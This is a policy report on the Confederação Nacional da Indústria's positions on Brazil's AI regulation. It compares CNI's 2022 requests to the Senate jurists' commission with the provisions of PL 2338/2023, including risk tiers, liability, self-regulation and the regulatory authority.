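# How Brazil's National Confederation of Industry responded to the Senate jurists' AI draft and to PL 2338/2023

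## CNI, the jurists' commission and the path of the bill

The Confederação Nacional da Indústria (CNI), which represents Brazilian industry, contributed to Brazil's artificial intelligence bill in two stages. In 2022 it testified before, and wrote to, a commission of legal experts whom the Senate had asked to draft an AI law. CNI gave this advice before the draft was written, so it was not an assessment of the commission's text. The commission delivered its draft in December 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill). In the second stage, CNI commented on the bill itself.

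### CNI and its innovation forum

Companies join employers' unions for their trade and region, the unions form a federation of industries in each state and in the Federal District, and the 27 federations make up CNI. Its members therefore include food processors, carmakers and builders. An AI law would affect many of them as users of systems that others built. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial é apresentado no Senado Federal*, a note from the law firm BMA, explain that the bill as filed places duties on "operators", meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally, as well as on the suppliers who develop one.

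CNI lobbies Congress mostly in the open. It sends speakers to committee hearings, writes technical notes on draft legislation, and publishes the *Agenda Legislativa da Indústria*, a yearly catalogue of pending bills that matter to industry, with CNI's position for or against each. State federations can also speak for themselves, so when Fiesp, the São Paulo federation, sends a director to a hearing, his statements do not commit CNI.

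CNI also works on technology policy through the Mobilização Empresarial pela Inovação, a forum it founded in 2008 to bring executives together around innovation. CNI says more than 500 business leaders take part. AI concerns the confederation as both innovation policy and a legal problem, and its choice of speakers in 2024 reflected this. It sent its director of technology and innovation to one Senate hearing on the bill and a lawyer to another.

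### Three bills and a request for a substitute

At the start of 2022 the Senate had several AI bills pending, three of which it would ask the jurists to rework. Senator Styvenson Valentim had proposed PL 5.051/2019, on principles for the use of AI, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had proposed PL 872/2021, on its use more generally. The third, PL 21/2020 by federal deputy Eduardo Bismarck, set out foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and applying AI. It was the furthest along, since the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed it and sent it to the Senate at the end of September 2021. The jurists' mandate did not cover another pending bill, Valentim's PL 5.691/2019 on a national AI policy.

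The procedural record for PL 21/2020, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020), includes a letter of 25 November 2021 in which the Frente Parlamentar Mista do Empreendedorismo, a caucus of legislators that promotes entrepreneurship, asked the Senate to take up the bill and approve it. Three days earlier, Senator Rodrigo Cunha had asked for the science and technology committee to examine it first. On 3 February 2022, the Senate's leadership joined the three bills because they dealt with related subjects.

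That left the Senate with overlapping texts. In Act 4 of 2022, the president of the Senate asked a commission of jurists to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single new text that replaces the ones under discussion. The mandate covered "principles, rules, guidelines and foundations", adding "rules" to the terms in the title of PL 21/2020. The addition matters because a law of principles can declare that AI must not discriminate and still leave open who has to check for discrimination, when they must do it, and who is liable if nobody does.

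Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (the highest court for questions of federal statute), presided over the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. The other members were also legal experts, so trade associations had to make their case from outside, at public hearings from April 2022 or in written contributions until the middle of the year. CNI did both. The final report was added to the Senate's file on the three bills on 8 December 2022 and takes up some 900 pages of the official gazette.

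### From the jurists' report to the Senate vote

The main later dates come from the record of PL 21/2020 and from Senado Federal's record of the new bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2022 | The Senate attaches the jurists' final report to the three joined bills |
| 3 May 2023 | Pacheco's bill enters the Senate as PL 2338/2023 |
| 16 August 2023 | The Senate sends it, with the older bills, to a temporary committee on AI (CTIA) |
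| 5 December 2024 | The CTIA approves a substitute text |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate approves the substitute |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends the approved text to the Chamber of Deputies |

The Senate's entry dates the bill's filing to 3 May 2023. Palhares and Villela give 3 April, but the Senate is the better authority on when it received the bill. The date could affect how a statement is classified, because there was no bill yet in April 2023 and anything a business group said that month was a comment on the jurists' draft.

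Business groups wrote to the Senate between the jurists' report and the filing of the bill, but Senado Federal lists no letter from CNI in that period. On 13 February 2023 ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, and a second organisation, listed only as "MCB", asked the Senate not to vote on the jurists' text before a broad public consultation. ABES forwarded a position of "the business sector" the same day and sent detailed comments on 23 March, and it is the only listed author of those two documents. CNI may have made its views known elsewhere in those months, but the ABES letters are not evidence that it did.

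Once the bill reached the CTIA, Senator Eduardo Gomes became its rapporteur and the committee held ten hearings from 17 October to 1 November 2023. The first was about the jurists' report, and Mendes and four other members of the commission spoke. CNI does not appear among the speakers at any of them, even at the 1 November hearing on AI in industry, agriculture, finance and the public sector. Fiesp appears among the speakers at a hearing on cybercrime.

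CNI's two appearances came the following year. On 1 July 2024 Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, its director of technology and innovation, spoke at a hearing on how the law should sort AI systems by risk. On 4 September Christina Aires Correa Lima de Siqueira Dias, a CNI lawyer, represented the confederation's president, Ricardo Alban, at a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. According to Senado Federal, the rapporteur had presented a substitute on 7 June, a new report on 18 June and a further revision on 4 July, and on 9 July the committee postponed its decision at Senator Marcos Rogério's request. Because the bill was already under revision when CNI's speakers appeared, a complaint from that period may concern the rapporteur's wording more than the jurists'.

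On 5 December 2024, the CTIA approved a version of the bill that included 27 amendments in full and dozens more in part. Senators proposed another 45 on the floor but withdrew 14, and the rapporteur recommended rejecting the rest. The Senate approved the substitute on 10 December, with four senators recorded against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The vote also sent seven other AI bills to the archive, including PL 21/2020, which the entrepreneurship caucus had wanted passed three years earlier.

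### In the Chamber of Deputies

Under Article 65 of Brazil's constitution, a bill approved by one house goes to the other for review, and it returns to the first house if the second amends it. This gives the Chamber a reason to agree on changes with the Senate in advance, and efforts to reach that agreement have delayed the vote. By March 2026 the bill was before a special committee of deputies, and CGI.br, the multi-stakeholder committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, had asked the Chamber to leave adequate time between publishing the rapporteur's new text and holding the final vote.

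On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Motta said the text was still being prepared and progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The unfinished text was the report by Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, which Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described as a regulatory vacuum for companies. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

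The bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). On 27 November, Prado's article about a separate bill on large technology companies, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026), still referred to the rapporteur of the AI regulation. This is consistent with the bill still being pending, although the October notice is stronger evidence. PL 2338/2023 has no legal force until both houses agree on a text and the president signs it.

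### The legal terms

Industry and the jurists disagree mostly about a few legal concepts, all of which one example can illustrate. Suppose a manufacturer buys an AI system that screens job applications. The bill as filed treats recruitment as a high-risk use, meaning that it is lawful but carries extra duties because of its serious effects on people.

Ex ante regulation requires a firm to meet certain duties before it puts a system into use. Palhares and Villela explain that, under the bill as filed, the supplier of the hiring tool would have to assess its risk before putting it on the market. Because the tool is high-risk, it would then require an algorithmic impact assessment and a notice to the authorities. The alternative is to let firms deploy systems freely and penalise them if harm results. Early duties can prevent harm that no fine would undo, but every firm in the category bears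 their cost, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone.

Under the text that reached the Chamber, a firm "may" carry out the preliminary risk assessment, whereas the bill as filed required it. CGI.br calls this a contradiction, since firms need the assessment to find out whether the high-risk duties apply to them. The committee wants the obligation restored, with a simplified version for small companies and low-impact systems.

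Liability rules determine who pays for harm after it occurs. Under fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), a rejected applicant who sues has to prove that the manufacturer or its supplier acted wrongly, for instance by never testing the tool for bias. Under strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the applicant has to prove only that there was harm and that the system caused it, so a firm that took every reasonable precaution still pays. A reversed burden of proof falls between the two, because fault still matters but the firm has to show that it was not at fault. The bill as filed applied strict liability to high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof to the rest.

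Brazilian law already uses both fault-based and strict liability. The Civil Code starts from fault but allows strict liability where a statute provides for it or where an activity is risky by nature, and the consumer code holds most suppliers strictly liable. PL 21/2020 had made fault the default for AI. Supporters of strict liability here usually argue that an applicant cannot see inside the system and so has little hope of proving carelessness. Opponents usually respond that a firm gains less from being careful if care is no defence, and may decide not to use the technology.

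Under regulated self-regulation (*autorregulação regulada*), the law sets minimum standards and each sector writes and enforces its own detailed code, with the state able to intervene if necessary. For the hiring tool, the statute might require fair treatment of applicants, while an industry body decides which tests a system must pass. In the risk assessment described above, by contrast, a firm judges its own system against categories set by the legislature or a regulator. How much a sector gains from regulated self-regulation depends on how detailed the legal minimum is and whether a regulator can overrule the code.

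## What CNI asked the jurists for in 2022

CNI made its case to the jurists twice, at a public hearing on 29 April 2022 and in a technical note emailed on 30 June. Both came months before the jurists' draft existed. CNI was working from PL 21/2020 and titled the note as guidelines for that bill.

### Sagazio's testimony

Gianna Sagazio, then CNI's director of innovation, spoke by video on a panel about the experience of different sectors, in place of CNI's president at the time, Robson Braga de Andrade. According to the Senate transcript, she presented AI as essential to the next stage of manufacturing, because it lets machines process information and make decisions without a central controller and because other technologies build on it. She cited Indústria 2027, a study by CNI's innovation forum, which found that disruptive technologies were already affecting every production system. On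 that view, a law that slows adoption hurts factories that compete with foreign ones, as well as software companies.

To show what was at stake, Sagazio cited projections from the consultancy PwC that AI could add about US$16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or nearly 15% of global GDP, and about US$0.5 trillion in Latin America, a little over 5% of the region's GDP. PwC's *Sizing the prize* puts the global total at $15.7 trillion, with $6.6 trillion from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from effects on consumption. These estimates of the gains from adopting AI support the claim that Brazil has a lot to lose if firms stay away from it, but they don't measure the cost of regulation or show that any particular rule would keep firms away. PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) doesn't help opponents of regulation either. It projects a gain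 of 15 points by 2035 in the best case, but only 8% or 1% in scenarios with less trust and co-operation, and it makes the gain conditional on responsible deployment and clear governance.

Some details in the transcript need correcting. Sagazio said that 83% of manufacturing would fully adopt AI within three to seven years, but PwC's sector percentages are shares of AI use cases, so she probably meant 83% of AI uses in manufacturing. The transcript gives global venture capital investment in AI in 2020 as US$80 million. In *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, the OECD estimated close to US$75 billion, so "million" should almost certainly be "billion". The "PL 2.120" that a CNI working group was to discuss on 9 May is PL 21/20 with the digits run together.

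Sagazio called it normal and fundamental for societies to protect themselves. She said algorithms fail, however intelligent they are, and listed areas where failure matters: health, accidents with self-driving cars, public security, racial and gender prejudice, the spread of hatred, and privacy. She also endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which Brazil has signed and which include transparency and accountability. She asked that the state protect people "sem engessar a inovação" (literally, "without putting innovation in a plaster cast"). In her testimony, she named no rule that would do this and took no position on liability, a regulator or duties before deployment.

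Three other industry bodies gave the jurists fuller testimony that day. Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists speakers from P&D Brasil, an association of manufacturers that develop their own technology; Brasscom, which represents information technology companies; and Febraban, the federation of banks. CNI made many of the same points two months later, usually in fewer words, and often left out an argument that these speakers had given.

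### The requests in the technical note

CNI's *Diretrizes para o Projeto de Lei 21/2020 que trata de Inteligência Artificial* (2022) has a short introduction and 21 guidelines, most of them a sentence or two long. Its premise is that AI brings both large benefits and risks, and that governance rules are the best way to deal with the risks. Eight of the guidelines contain CNI's main requests for the law.

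CNI first asked for a definition of AI that was clear enough to give firms legal certainty, flexible enough to cover new technology, and aligned with the OECD's. The OECD definition quoted in the note covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A shared definition would help firms that sell abroad, and CNI separately asked for international co-operation to avoid fragmented rules. It is less clear whether the OECD definition would give firms legal certainty. Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban warned the jurists that a broad concept would catch software that banks had used for years. Brasscom's *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2022) gives the same warning, and then recommends the OECD wording. That wording does not require a system to learn from data, so an ordinary program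 that recommends when to service a machine might fall under it.

CNI's second request was to limit ex ante regulation to cases of high risk to fundamental rights, with criteria that distinguish between types of technology and their effects in different sectors. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, speaking for P&D Brasil, made the best case for this. He argued that many industrial uses of AI carry little risk, and that the same technology can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A driverless vehicle sowing seeds on a farm, for example, poses less danger than a driverless car on a city street. Imposing the same duties on both could make the farm vehicle uneconomic without making anyone safer. Brasscom went further, arguing in its written submission that legislators who regulate in advance rely on predictions and so tend to write rigid rules. That worry is fair for low-risk systems, but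 CNI's position is easier to defend because it accepts early duties where the danger is greatest.

However, CNI did not name any high-risk uses or propose who should classify them, and the cost to industry depends heavily on both. Its threshold could also be disputed in the case of a factory robot that might injure a worker, because some would treat that risk as a matter of machine safety and others as one of fundamental rights. Other business groups wanted even less in the statute. In ABES and Fecomercio-SP's *Contribuições do setor empresarial aos trabalhos da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), sent on 10 June, 18 organisations, not including CNI, advised the legislator not to define risk parameters and to let regulators judge risk in context, after the fact.

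CNI's third request was that the law take existing duties into account, to avoid overlap and keep the response proportionate. It also wanted the state to map regulatory barriers to AI and find legislation that needed updating. Yamaji had given the jurists the example of a bank, which already answers to the Central Bank for operational risk and must also follow the general data protection law (LGPD), consumer law and bank secrecy rules. She feared that a bank could be punished twice for the same conduct. A manufacturer with an AI hiring tool has a milder version of this problem, since the LGPD already governs the applicants' data.

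For the detailed rules, CNI proposed regulated self-regulation, in which each sector would supervise compliance and update its code as the technology changed. Audits of firms' processes could then give buyers a reason to trust a product. The law's minimum standards would be compulsory for high-risk AI and voluntary for the rest. CNI was asking for stronger legislation than PL 21/2020, the bill the Chamber had passed, which speakers at the hearings criticized for having no means of enforcement and no sanctions.

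According to CJSUBIA's *Relatório final*, the report of the jurists' commission, the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida told a hearing that companies which stand to profit from AI products should not simply regulate themselves. CNI's compulsory minimum partly answers this objection, because a sector could not use its own code to escape the statute. But CNI assigned supervision to the sectors and did not mention a public backstop if a sector enforced its code badly. The 18 organisations mentioned state powers to inspect and punish in that case.

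CNI also asked for regulatory sandboxes for innovative high-risk technologies, which its own scheme would burden most. In a sandbox, firms test a product with a regulator supervising, usually under relaxed rules. CNI also proposed policy prototyping, which means trying out alternative rules before the state adopts one. Of its requests, policy prototyping best addresses the weakness in the PwC figures, because a trial could produce evidence about what a rule costs firms and whether it protects anyone.

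CNI asked the jurists, in a single line, to avoid creating new authorities to govern AI. It gave no reason, though its wish to avoid overlapping rules suggests one. Sergio Paulo Gallindo of Brasscom had argued in April that existing agencies know their fields better than a new body would, and that Anvisa, the health regulator, was the part of government best placed to assess medical AI. He suggested co-ordinating the agencies through an advisory council modelled on CGI.br, with members from several sectors. Yamaji doubted that Brazil was ready for a dedicated AI body.

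P&D Brasil differed on this point. Camargo wanted the law itself to settle who would regulate, either by defining the regulatory model or by establishing a central regulator to set basic rules and co-ordinate the sectoral regulators. He also asked for a clear list of sanctions. He argued that firms need stability to compete. Relying on existing agencies also leaves a gap, as Yamaji herself pointed out, because most businesses in Brazil are not in regulated sectors. The Central Bank regulates banks and Anvisa regulates drug makers, but a furniture factory that uses AI to screen job applicants has no sectoral regulator. CNI represents many such firms, but it did not explain who would apply the high-risk rules to them.

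CNI asked for a fault-based liability rule similar to the one that it found in the LGPD, citing the number of actors involved. One company may build the model behind a hiring tool, another may supply data, a third may adapt the product, and a manufacturer may then use it. Under strict liability, the manufacturer could have to pay for a defect that somebody else introduced. Camargo had similarly argued that small suppliers, which might contribute one component out of dozens, should not carry the same responsibility as large ones.

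A long chain also makes it harder for the victim, who has to find out which of these firms was careless. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor, told the jurists that proving a developer's fault would be too great a burden for the person harmed. Her colleague Anderson Schreiber said that PL 21/2020's preference for fault-based liability made no sense in a legal system that would generally apply strict liability to such cases. He also opposed any single regime for all uses of AI. They spoke on 13 May, seven weeks before CNI sent its note, but CNI did not respond to their arguments.

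The comparison with the LGPD is also less straightforward than CNI suggested. Gallindo recommended the same model but called it "improper" fault-based liability, a regime that does not fit the usual choice between fault and strict liability. Yamaji also supported fault-based liability but accepted that the law might reverse the burden of proof, which would address much of Mulholland's objection. P&D Brasil wanted liability to rise with risk and cited a 2020 European Parliament resolution that kept the fault rule for low-risk systems. CNI asked for fault-based liability without distinguishing between levels of risk and did not say who should bear the burden of proof.

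Finally, CNI wanted the law to respect industrial and commercial secrets "where applicable", again as the LGPD does. It accepted transparency and explainability as principles, but wanted the law to weigh them against the need to prevent unfair competition. A supplier that had to disclose exactly how its hiring tool ranks people might reveal its main asset to rivals, but a rejected applicant may need some of that information to contest the result. The words "where applicable" suggest that CNI expected some exceptions to secrecy, but CNI offered no test for when they should apply.

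Most of the other guidelines concern what the state should do for AI:

- **Funding:** public money for AI research by universities together with companies, use of the incentives in Brazil's innovation law (Lei 10.973/2004), and partnerships to help new AI companies start.
- **Skills:** investment from basic education to postgraduate study, retraining for workers whose jobs change, a survey of the skills that industry lacks, and policies to attract and keep researchers.
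- **Data:** incentives to share public databases for research and development, and to remove bias from the data that AI systems use.

These requests take up about as much of the note as the regulatory ones, and suggest that CNI thought of the AI law partly as industrial policy. Gallindo told the hearing that public investment in AI in Brazil came to only 1.3% of what business was spending, which helps explain this view.

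### Who took part in the consultation

The commission had a reason to hear a wide range of people. Ação Educativa's *A importancia da Participacao Social na Regulacao da Inteligencia Artificial no Brasil* (2024) recounts that civil society groups had criticised it for having no Black or Indigenous members and for neglecting regional balance and the interests of people affected by AI. The more varied list of speakers at the hearings solved part of the problem.

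The four days of hearings had 12 panels and 61 speakers, and the written consultation received 103 contributions. García and Venturini (2024) counted the participants by sector in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*. Their totals below are slightly higher because they counted some participants under more than one sector.

| Sector | Hearings | Written contributions |
|---|---|---|
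| Academia | 26 (41%) | 13 (12%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30%) | 37 (35%) |
| Civil society | 13 (21%) | 19 (18%) |
| Government | 5 (8%) | 6 (6%) |
| Individuals | none | 30 (29%) |

The commission chose the speakers, and academics, most of them lawyers, were the largest group. Anyone could send a written submission, and the private sector sent the most. Associations such as CNI sent 32 of the 37 private-sector submissions. García and Venturini link this to the staff and money that a written submission takes. Each sector's share is uncertain because most of the 30 "individual" contributions came from people who belonged to an institution in one of the other sectors.

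The number of participants is a poor measure of influence, and others outside business also wanted much of what CNI wanted. According to CJSUBIA's summary of the hearings, most speakers favoured regulation by sector, and the dominant view was in favour of a risk-based law. They disagreed more sharply about liability. Brasscom and Febraban defended a fault rule that several law professors attacked, although one academic, Ivar Hartmann, called strict liability on its own the worst option. Among the written contributions, García and Venturini found none from trade unions or other workers' groups, with the possible exception of an association of Black jurists.

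## What the jurists wrote, and where it departs from CNI's requests

The commission approved its report unanimously on 1 December 2022 and sent it to the president of the Senate five days later. When Pacheco filed the jurists' text as PL 2338/2023, he repeated much of their reasoning in his justification for the bill.

### Why the jurists went beyond principles

The statement of reasons in CJSUBIA's report gives the law two aims. The first is to protect people whom AI already affects every day, for example when a system decides whether they qualify for credit or a public benefit. The second is to make oversight predictable enough for firms to innovate with legal certainty. The jurists started from the premise of no trade-off between protecting rights and economic development. They offered no evidence for it, and neither their statement nor Pacheco's justification estimates what compliance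 would cost.

The jurists' draft combines risk-based regulation, which adds duties as the potential harm grows, with rights-based regulation, which gives affected people rights they can assert against the firm whatever the system's risk category. Everyone affected by AI has a right to basic information. People have stronger rights, such as human review, when a decision has legal effects or a significant impact on them.

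The jurists wanted to reduce the gap between what a firm knows about its system and what the people subject to it know. They therefore wanted impact assessments published, so that the public could also debate the risks. IDP's *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* similarly presents rights as a way to mitigate discrimination, opacity and inaccurate results. The jurists also declined to copy foreign rules wholesale. They cited Brazil's structural inequalities, above all racism, and took their definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism.

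The case against a law of principles comes mostly from the hearings. CJSUBIA names twelve speakers who wanted concrete provisions and four who preferred to keep the law general. Luca Belli, a law professor, said that a law would be useless unless people could translate it into specific, intelligible obligations. But Caitlin Mulholland thought that going beyond principles was premature, and Diogo Cortiz warned that too much detail in a general law could make the technology unviable.

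Most private-sector submissions praised the principles-based approach, but CNseg, the insurers' confederation, also wanted binding rules, and Fecomercio-SP conceded that principles alone would not ensure adequate risk assessments. CNI asked for compulsory minimum standards for high-risk AI, which put it closer to these two than to the other business groups.

### Who supported the bill

In a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) objected that PL 21/2020 contained no impact assessment or oversight arrangements. Like Mulholland, they thought its fault rule placed too heavy a burden on victims, since even an AI system's developers may not understand how it works. Pereira had recommended a mix of rights and risk assessment to the jurists at a hearing. The coalition qualified its support, calling in the note for more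 debate on facial recognition, banned uses and the supervisory authority.

Eight trade union confederations also asked the Senate to pass the bill. García and Venturini had found that organised labour was almost absent from the 2022 written consultation. In a joint note, the confederations (Centrais Sindicais) welcomed human review and the impact assessment, and pointed out that AI can influence promotions and dismissals. They wanted employers to negotiate such changes with unions, but the bill as filed does not provide for collective bargaining.

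PL 2338/2023 also had academic support. Oliveira Neto (2023), in *Paradigma jurídico-político-econômico-administrativo do Estado Moderno*, a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, scored five Brazilian and international texts on how well they combine self-regulation with state enforcement. He found that PL 21/2020 relied too heavily on self-regulation and rated PL 2338/2023 "exemplary". He devised the indicators himself and applied them to the wording of each text, so his rating covers the bill's design and can't predict how well a regulator would enforce it.

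### What the bill required

The bill as filed, published by Senado Federal, has 45 articles. Article 4 defines AI as a computer system designed to infer how to reach given objectives, through machine learning or through logic and knowledge representation, and to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence real or virtual environments. This is close to the OECD wording that CNI had quoted. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, note that the jurists drew on OECD recommendations, as PL 21/2020 had. The reference to logic leaves the banks' worry about old software unresolved, since a program that applies hand-written rules could still count as AI.

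Article 13 requires suppliers to assess the risk of every system before it goes on the market or into service. Articles 14 and 15 deal with uses outside ordinary manufacturing. Article 14 bans three: subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups to the same end, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state. Article 15 restricts continuous remote biometric identification by the police in public spaces.

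Article 17 lists 14 high-risk uses, including recruitment, the management of workers, credit scoring and health care. It covers autonomous vehicles only where their use could endanger people, so it probably would not cover P&D Brasil's example of a driverless seeder on an empty field. Industrial robots are not on the list. Under article 18, the authority can add uses that meet at least one of nine criteria, but it must first consult the public and any sector regulator and analyse the regulatory impact. Some of the criteria are broad, such as deployment on a large scale.

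People affected by AI have a right to information before they use or contract for a system (article 7). They can also request an explanation, which the firm must give free of charge within 15 days, a deadline it can extend once (article 8). If a decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on them, they can contest it and ask for human review (articles 9 and 10).

Suppliers and operators of any AI system must have basic governance measures, including information security and controls against biased data (article 19). For high-risk systems, they must also keep documentation and automatic logs, test reliability and provide human oversight (article 20). They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment of these systems, share it with the authority and keep it up to date (articles 22 to 25). The assessment's conclusions are public, except for trade secrets (article 26).

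Fines under article 36 can reach 2% of a private group's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per infraction. That ceiling limits the fine only for groups with revenue above R$2.5 billion. The authority can also suspend a system, which could cost a manufacturer more than the fine if its production depends on the system.

### CNI's requests beside the bill

The table compares CNI's eight main requests of June 2022 with the bill. The verdicts come from this report's comparison of the two texts, not from CNI.

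| CNI's request | Bill as filed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition aligned with the OECD's | Similar wording, with techniques added (art. 4) | Met |
| Ex ante rules only for high risk to fundamental rights | Heaviest duties for high-risk systems (arts. 20, 22), but some for every system (arts. 13, 19) | Partly met |
| No overlap with existing law | Regulators must coordinate (art. 34), but penalties under other laws still apply (art. 36) | Partly met |
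| Regulated self-regulation | Associations may write codes (art. 30), but the authority supervises | Partly met |
| Sandboxes and policy prototyping | Sandboxes (arts. 38–41); no prototyping | Partly met |
| No new authority | A central authority, which could be an existing body (arts. 32–33) | Partly met |
| Fault-based liability | Strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others (art. 27) | Refused for high risk, partly met for the rest |
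| Respect for trade secrets | Protected in articles 20, 26 and 43, but not mentioned in the right to explanation (art. 8) | Partly met |

The requests described as "partly met" were met to very different degrees. CNI got most of what it wanted on sandboxes, although participants remain liable for any harm to third parties (article 41). Article 35 also requires a regulatory impact analysis before the authority issues rules, which serves some of the purpose of policy prototyping. CNI got much less on self-regulation, where it had wanted the sectors themselves to supervise compliance. An association such as CNI could write a code and the authority could approve it, but following the code would count only as a sign of good faith when the authority sets a penalty.

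The bill also left out most of the industrial policy CNI had requested, including research funding and worker training. CNI had asked the state to encourage the removal of bias from data, but articles 19 and 20 required firms to adopt controls against bias.

### Duties for systems that are not high-risk

CNI wanted minimum standards to be voluntary for systems that are not high-risk. Under the bill, a low-risk system still needs a preliminary assessment and basic governance, and its operator must respect the rights of anyone the system affects. The supplier and operator must also report serious incidents (article 31).

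The argument for assessing every system is that someone has to classify them by risk. Suppliers benefit from a low classification because it exempts them from the impact assessment. Article 13 therefore requires them to keep a record when they conclude that a system is not high-risk, and lets the authority reclassify it. If the classification assessment were voluntary, a supplier could skip it and the authority would have no record to check.

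Sergio Paulo Gallindo of Brasscom had objected to sorting systems this early, telling the jurists that risk levels would become clear only as the technology developed and that rules should come as late as possible. This is a better argument against a fixed list than against an assessment, because a supplier can revise an assessment. The cost of assessments is a more serious objection. A firm with dozens of small industrial systems would depend on dozens of assessments, including for systems that make no decisions about people. Article 32 lets the authority ease some conditions and requirements for small firms and startups, but the bill offers no similar relief for harmless systems in larger firms.

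A one-page assessment for systems that do not affect people would remove much of this burden and still leave a record. CNI's case for voluntary governance measures is also stronger for these systems, because several of the measures in article 19 exist to protect people who interact with AI or whose data it uses.

### Who pays for harm

The jurists justified their liability rule as proportionate because it becomes stricter as the risk increases. The bill also limits each firm's strict liability to the extent of its participation in the harm (article 27), which partly addresses CNI's concern about long supply chains. A firm is not liable if it proves that it did not supply, use or profit from the system, or that the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an external event beyond its control (article 28).

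This rule went against the advice of several law professors as well as industry. At the hearing on liability, Anderson Schreiber, Mulholland and Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes said the AI bill should not deal with liability. Guedes thought grading liability by risk was an intelligent idea, but that Brazil was not ready to define the grades. But their advice would not have given CNI what it wanted, because they preferred to rely on existing law, which Schreiber and Mulholland thought would usually lead to strict liability for AI.

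CNI and the bill differ less than they appear to on liability for systems that are not high-risk. Liability for these systems still depends on fault, and Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban had been open to reversing the burden of proof. The conflict is mainly over high-risk systems, where having taken care is no defence against liability.

CNI's appeal to the LGPD does not settle that conflict, because lawyers disagree about which liability rule the LGPD contains. The statute makes a firm pay for harm it causes by violating data protection law, but does not specify whether the firm must have been at fault. Some lawyers read this as fault-based liability, since a firm that obeyed the law owes nothing, while others read it as strict liability, since the victim need not prove carelessness. Gallindo told the jurists that legal scholars and the Superior Tribunal de Justiça accepted an intermediate reading,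 the "improper" fault-based liability that he recommended.

Under the LGPD, a firm can avoid liability by proving that it did not break data protection law. Article 28 of the bill has a similar list of defences but omits this one, so a firm could complete every test and assessment for a high-risk system and still have to compensate someone it harmed.

Ivar Hartmann had suggested to the jurists that firms that chose to follow a set of specific good practices should be exempt from strict liability. This would give firms a stronger reason to be careful than the bill does, but some victims of compliant firms would receive nothing. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could pay them without making one firm bear the whole loss. All four speakers on the liability panel favoured some form of insurance or fund, while warning that the details were unsettled, but the bill as filed includes neither.

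### One authority or many

CNI's request to avoid new authorities had support outside business. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the research institute IP.rec, opposed creating a new authority for each subject that comes under regulation. Virgílio Almeida, who had argued against leaving firms to regulate themselves, doubted that a new agency could recruit enough qualified staff. Fernando Filgueiras, a professor at the Federal University of Goiás, proposed using existing agencies under common criteria written into the law.

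Hartmann, by contrast, wanted a dedicated, independent agency because he thought a decentralised system could not handle the subject. Belli accepted sector regulation but warned that regulators might issue conflicting rules. The jurists tried to combine these positions. Article 32 has the executive designate an authority, article 33 makes it the central body for applying the law, and article 34 requires it to coordinate with sector regulators through a permanent forum.

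The executive could assign the role to an existing body, such as the data protection authority, which would technically meet CNI's request. The unions criticised the bill for leaving the creation of the authority to the executive. They argued from experience with the LGPD that an effective authority was crucial. The bill also does not guarantee the authority's independence.

A central authority makes most sense for the many manufacturers that have no sector regulator, and is harder to justify for banks or drug makers, which already have one. Article 34 does not specify whose view prevails if the central authority and a sector regulator disagree. Penalties under other laws still apply, but the authority must take into account final administrative penalties already imposed for the same act (article 36), which reduces the risk of double punishment but does not rule it out.

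### Two systems in one factory

Suppose a furniture maker with annual revenue of R$200 million buys two AI systems from different suppliers. One uses cameras to find cracked panels on the production line. The other ranks job applicants' CVs. The furniture maker is the operator of both.

The inspection system is not on the high-risk list. Its supplier must assess the risk before selling it and keep a record of the result. The furniture maker needs basic governance measures, such as information security, but it has little to explain to anyone because the system evaluates panels rather than people. If managers used the same cameras to measure how fast employees work, the full set of duties would apply, because monitoring workers' performance is high-risk under Article 17.

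If the system misses a crack and a chair collapses under a customer, the consumer code's strict liability still applies (article 29). If the system rejects thousands of undamaged panels, the furniture maker suffers the loss and could rely on article 27's presumption that the AI supplier was at fault. Many of CNI's members buy AI, and a pure fault rule would make it harder for them to recover such losses.

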